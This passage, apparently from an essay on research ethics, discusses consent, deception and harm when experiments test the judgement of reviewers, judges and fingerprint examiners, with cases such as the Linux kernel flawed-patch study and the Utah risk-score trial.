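| The waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare | Reviewers do their usual work on real papers | Reviewers give up their evenings for an invented paper, without pay |
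| The research is not practicable without the waiver | Even a general notice would change the behaviour under study | A general notice a few months earlier would have been enough |
| Subjects receive further information afterwards, where appropriate | Everyone gets an explanation when data collection ends | Reviewers find out by reading the published article |

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Many trials of bias would probably qualify, because professionals often face criticism of their work. Whether a trial qualifies depends largely on who can see individual results, since a ranking of named judges by how much a street address changed the fines they set is not part of daily life.

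The American Psychological Association's code lets psychologists proceed without consent in some studies of how well an organisation works, provided that the study cannot threaten anyone's employability and the researchers protect confidentiality. It allows deception only if the study has significant value and no honest method is feasible. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when each participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data.

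In a small profession, a reviewer who learns of the deception on Monday may tell a colleague who is due to take part on Tuesday. Delaying the debriefing until the trial ends avoids this, but it leaves people with a false belief for longer, so it is easier to justify in a trial that lasts two weeks than in one that lasts two years.

### Why an employer's permission is not enough

A hospital must give permission before researchers change what appears on its doctors' screens, but it cannot consent on the doctors' behalf. US rules require consent from the subject or, if the subject cannot decide, from someone with legal authority to act for them. An employer has no such authority over its staff. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of guidelines for trials that randomise whole groups, likewise says that people who control access to a group should not consent for its members.

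If the hospital learns which doctors follow wrong advice from a computer, it may want to retrain them or let their contracts lapse. A doctor may also agree to take part only because her head of department asked. Researchers can reduce both problems by recruiting doctors themselves, keeping the list of participants from managers, and getting the hospital to agree in writing that it will never see individual results.

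Employers can reasonably reply that they change forms, deadlines and software all the time without asking anyone, and should be free to find out whether the changes work. Canadian rules allow this by exempting quality assurance from ethics review. *Menage a Quoi?* (Snell, 2015) used the exemption to study how many reviewers a fellowship application needs at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a government funder. The exemption depends on a study's purpose, however, and calling a study quality assurance does not change a reviewer's workload. Snell told the reviewers about the study anyway and asked for their consent online. Nobody refused, so asking for consent did little to hinder this study.

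### What researchers have told evaluators

Boudreau reports that Baxt and colleagues wrote to all the reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in the summer of 1994, two months before sending out their fictitious paper. They told the reviewers that the journal would soon evaluate their performance and that they could opt out, but not how or when the evaluation would take place. They then sent the paper to 262 available reviewers, of whom 203 returned a review.

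The letter kept the test a surprise, but it was a weak form of consent. A reviewer who did not reply may have agreed or may never have read it. Opting out could also have been awkward, because the researchers included the journal's editor in chief and two senior associate editors. The reviewers also got nothing in return for their work. If each review took three hours, they spent about 600 hours in total on a fictitious migraine trial. Boudreau notes that such studies did not generally count as research on human subjects at the time, but that Baxt and colleagues obtained ethics approval anyway.

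In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006), fingerprint examiners signed a form agreeing to be tested without their knowledge at some point in the next 12 months. A few months later, a colleague asked each of them to examine a pair of prints, saying it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in its search for the Madrid train bomber. In fact, each pair came from a criminal case in which the same examiner had declared a match in 2000. Four of the five examiners changed their minds. Three now saw a definite non-match, and one thought there was too little information to decide.

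This arrangement keeps the test a surprise while still obtaining consent, and is probably the best model for testing professionals at work. It also made recruitment difficult, because Dror and colleagues could use only volunteers whose old cases they could obtain covertly and who did not know the real Madrid print. With five examiners, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would change their minds runs from about 28% to over 99%. No examiner saw an old pair of prints again without the misleading story, so some of the reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency.

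The examiners consented to a surprise test, but that consent may not have covered a secret search through their past cases. The prints also came from real investigations with suspects. Dror and colleagues had two other experienced examiners check the five pairs without any background information, and both confirmed all the matches. If they had disagreed, the researchers would have held evidence of a mistaken identification in a real case. A plan for such a trial should specify who would receive that evidence.

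Large conferences usually rely on announcing the experiment to reviewers. In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, the organisers told all reviewers at the start that they would compare different forms of anonymity, but withheld the details. Such an announcement is honest, but it amounts to consent only if reviewers can decline to take part without losing their place at the conference. Organisers can at least limit the burden on reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues, for example, sent each reviewer no more than two extra requests.

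Peters and Ceci (1982) did not ask the evaluators for consent. According to Boudreau, they took 12 articles that psychology journals had published 18 to 32 months earlier and resubmitted them to the same journals. They replaced the authors' names and prestigious universities with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". The journals recognised three of the submissions and rejected eight of the other nine.

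Commentators debated the article's ethics and meaning in more than a dozen responses published alongside it. In the second half of the study, Peters and Ceci had planned to resubmit rejected papers by little-known authors under the names of famous ones. They had to cut this half short after editors detected the study and institutions intervened. It would also have put people who were neither editors nor reviewers at risk, by attaching well-known scientists' names to work they had not written.

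The lack of consent damaged the evidence as well as the researchers' relations with the journals. The remaining half of the evidence cannot show that prestige affected the decisions, since these journals rejected about 80% of submissions anyway. If each of the nine papers had an 80% chance of rejection, the journals would have rejected at least eight of them 44% of the time. Peters and Ceci had reason to withhold the details, because editors who expected resubmitted papers would have looked for them. But they could still have asked journals to agree to an unspecified test during the following year.

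### Flawed code for the Linux kernel

A dispute over the Linux kernel shows what can happen when researchers do not recognise evaluators as subjects. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on phones and servers around the world. Anyone can propose changes to it by email, and its maintainers, some of them volunteers, review them. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send the maintainers a few small fixes that would also have introduced security flaws.

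Wu and Lu wanted to know whether such changes could pass review. They said they had ensured that no flawed code reached users: as soon as a maintainer approved a change, they pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct version. They had not sought ethics approval beforehand because they did not consider the work to be research on people, and the university's review board later accepted that view.

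The maintainers were furious. In April 2021, after another student from the same group sent in unrelated changes that looked suspicious, a senior maintainer banned contributions from the whole university. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions and found most of them sound. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper.

The researchers had argued that they were studying a process, not individuals. But the process consisted of individuals deciding whether to approve code, and the experiment tested whether they noticed the flaw. The ban also affected people at the university who had nothing to do with the study. A standing agreement with the project's leaders, and volunteers who had signed up for a surprise test, would have avoided most of these problems.

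### A cover story and a second consent

In the reviewer-anchoring trial, by contrast, participants knew they were in a study, but Liu and colleagues gave them a false account of its purpose and staged a technical error. The researchers explained the deception as soon as the session ended. Participants had to agree again before their data could be used for the real purpose. They received $20, or $10 to $15 if they left early. The university's review board had approved the plan. Nobody withdrew or refused.

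A second consent, given after the deception is explained, is important because participants gave the first on the basis of a false description. It lets them decide what happens to their answers. However, people who feel foolish after the explanation may be the ones who showed the most bias, and if they withdraw their data, the bias will look smaller than it was. Researchers should therefore report how many people withdrew from each group.

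### Does consent spoil the measurement?

Researchers who want secrecy often cite the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. A trial by Godlee and colleagues (1998) allows a direct check for this effect in peer review. According to Boudreau, they took a paper that the medical journal BMJ had recently accepted and inserted eight errors with the authors' consent.

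About 420 reviewers, in four groups, learned from their invitation that the review was "part of a study into ways of improving peer review". The groups differed in whether reviewers saw the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports. A fifth group of about 60 received what looked like an ordinary request. Reviewers who knew about the study reported about as many of the eight errors as those who did not, with group averages between 1.7 and 2.1 and no statistically significant differences.

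This is encouraging, but the comparison was small. The researchers received only about 221 reports, of which about 28 came from the fifth group if it responded at the same rate as the others. Even if all the reviewers were equally skilled and chance alone determined which errors each one caught, the comparison could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.7 errors or more, which is over a third of the average. Differences in skill would make it less sensitive. The people who responded after hearing about the study may also have been unusually conscientious.

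More importantly, the informed reviewers knew that there was a study, but not that it involved planted errors. The result therefore supports giving people a general notice, but it is weak evidence about the effects of revealing the hypothesis. Finding errors also takes knowledge and effort, which a reviewer can't produce just because someone is watching, whereas a judge can much more easily ignore a number in a bar's name after learning that it is a test.

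Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans, who used 527 real manuscripts submitted to the BMJ, also left some reviewers unaware of the study and found "no apparent Hawthorne effect". In other settings the evidence is mixed. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, examined 19 studies, 12 of which found a statistically significant effect of some kind. In eight studies where people knew they were being observed or studied, the pooled odds of the behaviour in question were 1.21 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41). That would raise the frequency of a behaviour from 50% to about 55%.

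McCambridge and colleagues warn that the studies differ too much for a single figure to be reliable. Their review also includes three controlled studies of health professionals that found no effect. Overall, general notice seems unlikely to ruin most trials of professional judgement. Researchers who still worry can leave a random group uninformed, as both BMJ trials did, and ask the board to waive consent for that group alone.

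### People who never agreed to take part

Applicants, defendants and patients have the most to lose in these trials but are rarely asked for consent. In the Utah trial of a pretrial risk score, Imai and colleagues report that defendants did not know whether the judge had received the score. Asking them first would have been hard because the judge decided from a file soon after the arrest, without a hearing. A person who has just been arrested is also in a poor position to refuse.

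The researchers worked with the Utah judiciary, and judges could ignore the score. A court has a better claim to authorise such a trial than an employer has to volunteer its staff, since courts already decide what information judges receive. But the court's cooperation does not replace the defendants' consent. A review board must also consider whether the defendants are themselves subjects, because the researchers collected records of their later arrests and changed how the court handled their cases. US rules give extra protection to prisoners in research, including people held in jail before trial.

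Whether it is fair to withhold information depends partly on what would have happened without the trial. If a court has never used a risk score, defendants in the control group are treated as they would have been anyway. Withholding a score that the court already uses routinely deprives them of an assessment they would otherwise have had, so it needs a much better reason, such as serious doubts about whether the score helps.

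Two trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, both described by Boudreau, show how withholding an intervention can become harder to justify as evidence accumulates. Arnau and colleagues (2003) randomly added a statistical reviewer to some of 43 manuscripts. Those papers improved by about 1.35 points more than the others on a 36-item quality scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was therefore reasonable for Cobo and colleagues (2007) to withhold the extra reviewer from about half of a larger set of papers. This time the extra improvement was 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). A third such trial would be harder to defend, because the journal would have good reason to think it was giving some authors a worse review.

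Even a fair trial can leave people worse off. In Utah, the share of defendants released without cash bail was 5.3 percentage points lower when judges did not have the score. The control group contained about 5,000 people, so showing judges the score might have spared roughly 270 defendants cash bail. Some of those 270 might have committed new crimes if released. The trial was defensible because nobody could have known the result beforehand.

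Adding true and relevant information raises similar questions, but adding false information is much harder to justify. In the earlier example, a funder averages three reviewers' scores and supports the top 20% of proposals. If an invented low score leads one reviewer to take off half a point, a typical applicant's chance of success falls from 20% to about 15%. For every 100 applicants treated this way, about five would lose a grant and never learn why. Choosing these applicants by lottery would spread the risk evenly but would not justify creating it.

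### Keeping the treatment away from the decision

The simplest protection is to base decisions on the scores evaluators gave before the treatment and use the revised scores only for research. The Harvard competitions suit this method because reviewers recorded a first score before seeing the invented range. Which scores are used matters because, in part of the Harvard data, the revised scores changed which proposals ranked highest.

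This doesn't work if the treatment comes first, as it does when an anchor is printed on the cover sheet. Snell's fellowship competition suggests a solution. It had 406 applications, and each would normally go to three reviewers. The funder sent 100 of them, chosen at random, to three separate groups of three reviewers. Before the reviews began, software randomly picked the group whose scores would count. Neither staff nor reviewers knew which group that was, and reviewers did not know which applications had extra groups. The applicants never heard about the study, but each result still depended on three reviewers, as usual.

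A trial of anchoring could use the same design, although Snell was not testing for bias. The group whose reviews count towards the award would see the normal file and serve as the control. The second group would see the file with an invented high score, and the third with an invented low one. Every reviewer would have reason to take the task seriously, and no invented score could influence an award.

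This approach requires extra work. In Snell's competition, 200 of the 606 groups, or 600 individual reviews, did not count. Reviewers also have to know in advance that some of their reviews may not be used, which could make a few reviewers less careful. The organisers must keep the groups from talking to one another, because an invented score mentioned in conversation could influence the real decision.

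Researchers can also wait until the decision is final. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), as Boudreau describes, sent 150 proposals to new reviewers after the US National Science Foundation had decided which ones to fund. Pier and colleagues (2018) used old US National Institutes of Health applications that scientists had agreed to donate. They removed the names and gave the applications to 43 reviewers who knew that they were in a study. Neither study could cause anyone to lose a grant, but for the same reason neither shows exactly how reviewers behave when money is at stake.

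Correcting false information just before the decision is a weaker safeguard. An anchoring trial makes sense only if people might not fully adjust after a correction, so researchers cannot rely on a correction to undo the harm.

### Monitoring the trial and stopping it

In the bail trials, researchers could not keep the treatment from affecting bail decisions, because those decisions were what they wanted to study. In similar situations, medical researchers often appoint an independent committee that reviews the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. In a court, the committee would need to track what happens to defendants, including days in jail, missed hearings and new arrests, and not just the judge's bias.

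Its members should not work for the court, the researchers or the funder. Imai and colleagues acknowledge partial funding from Arnold Ventures, which also paid to develop the risk score they were testing. Such a connection makes outside monitoring more valuable, though it is not a sign of wrongdoing.

The committee also needs a rule for stopping the trial, to avoid overreacting to a chance difference or dismissing a real one. Suppose a court plans to randomise 2,000 defendants, and the committee, worried that the score will make judges harsher, checks the results once, after 1,000. If judges set cash bail for about 25% of people, the difference between two groups of 500 has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. One strict rule from medicine would stop the trial only if the p-value was below 0.001, which here means a difference of about 9 points. An increase of 8 points, or 40 more people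 with cash bail, would not stop the trial.

A committee can reasonably require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If it stopped whenever cash bail was at least 5.4 points more common with the score, it would wrongly stop 2.5% of trials in which the score had no effect. That error rate seems acceptable when the alternative is leaving people in jail to make sure of the result. Some events, such as finding an invented score in a real applicant's file, should stop a trial without any calculation.

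### Objections to experiments, and to doing without them

People may object even to a trial of two harmless policies. Meyer and colleagues (2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital wants doctors to follow a list of safety steps. People generally accepted either printing the list on doctors' badges or hanging it on the wall, but many disapproved of randomly assigning patients to one or the other to see which worked better. In other scenarios, however, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people disliked an experiment no more than the worse of its two policies. Aversion to experiments as such may therefore depend on the scenario.

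Officials have their own reasons to be reluctant about experiments. In an earlier survey, Briscese and List found that policymakers wanted fewer experiments after seeing that a popular type of programme had not worked. In their new survey, they ask about fear of press criticism, budget cuts and damage to officials' own reputations. These worries are understandable, but acting on them protects the institution rather than the people it serves.

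Other objections are stronger. A court that adopts a policy has to defend it in public and apply it to everyone, whereas researchers can expose a few people to a risk for the benefit of others and of their own careers. No institution would adopt planted errors or invented scores as a policy, so nobody can tell the people affected that the same thing might have happened to them without the trial. Deception also reduces trust. In peer review and open-source software, volunteers give their time because they assume that the work they receive is sincere. If they stop believing this, they may become more suspicious of strangers, which will harm honest newcomers.

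Untested practice also harms people. In the Madrid case, several experts from the FBI and elsewhere confirmed a wrong fingerprint match, and the police arrested an innocent man. Dror and colleagues write that the error came to light only through "rare and exceptional circumstances". The man had not consented to a method whose weaknesses nobody had properly tested. A court that introduces risk scores for every judge at once is also experimenting on all its defendants, and without a control group it may never discover that it is jailing the wrong people.

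This argument strongly supports comparing real policies when nobody knows which is better, and it would be a mistake to refuse because some people dislike experiments. It gives much weaker support for deceiving people who could have agreed in advance. The fingerprint examiners had consented, and the researchers still exposed a serious weakness. Researchers who want to proceed without consent should have to show that a trial with consent would fail, not merely that it would be slower or smaller.

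### Questions for a review board

- Could evaluators agree months in advance to an unspecified test? If the researchers think this would spoil the result, what is their evidence?
- Who will be able to connect a result with a named person, and could an employer or editor demand to see it?
- Will anyone with power over the evaluators learn who refused?
- How many hours of work will go into invented cases, and who will pay for them?
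- Which people outside the study could gain or lose, including those whose names, papers or old cases the researchers use?
- Would anyone in the control group lose something that they would have received without the trial?
- Could false information reach a real decision by any route, including a saved file or a chat between colleagues?
- Is the trial large enough to answer its question, or would it impose these costs for an uninformative result?
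- Who can stop the trial, what result would make them do so, and how soon would they see it?
- When will evaluators learn the truth, and what will happen to the data of those who then object?
- If the trial uncovers a possible mistake in a real case, who will tell the person affected?
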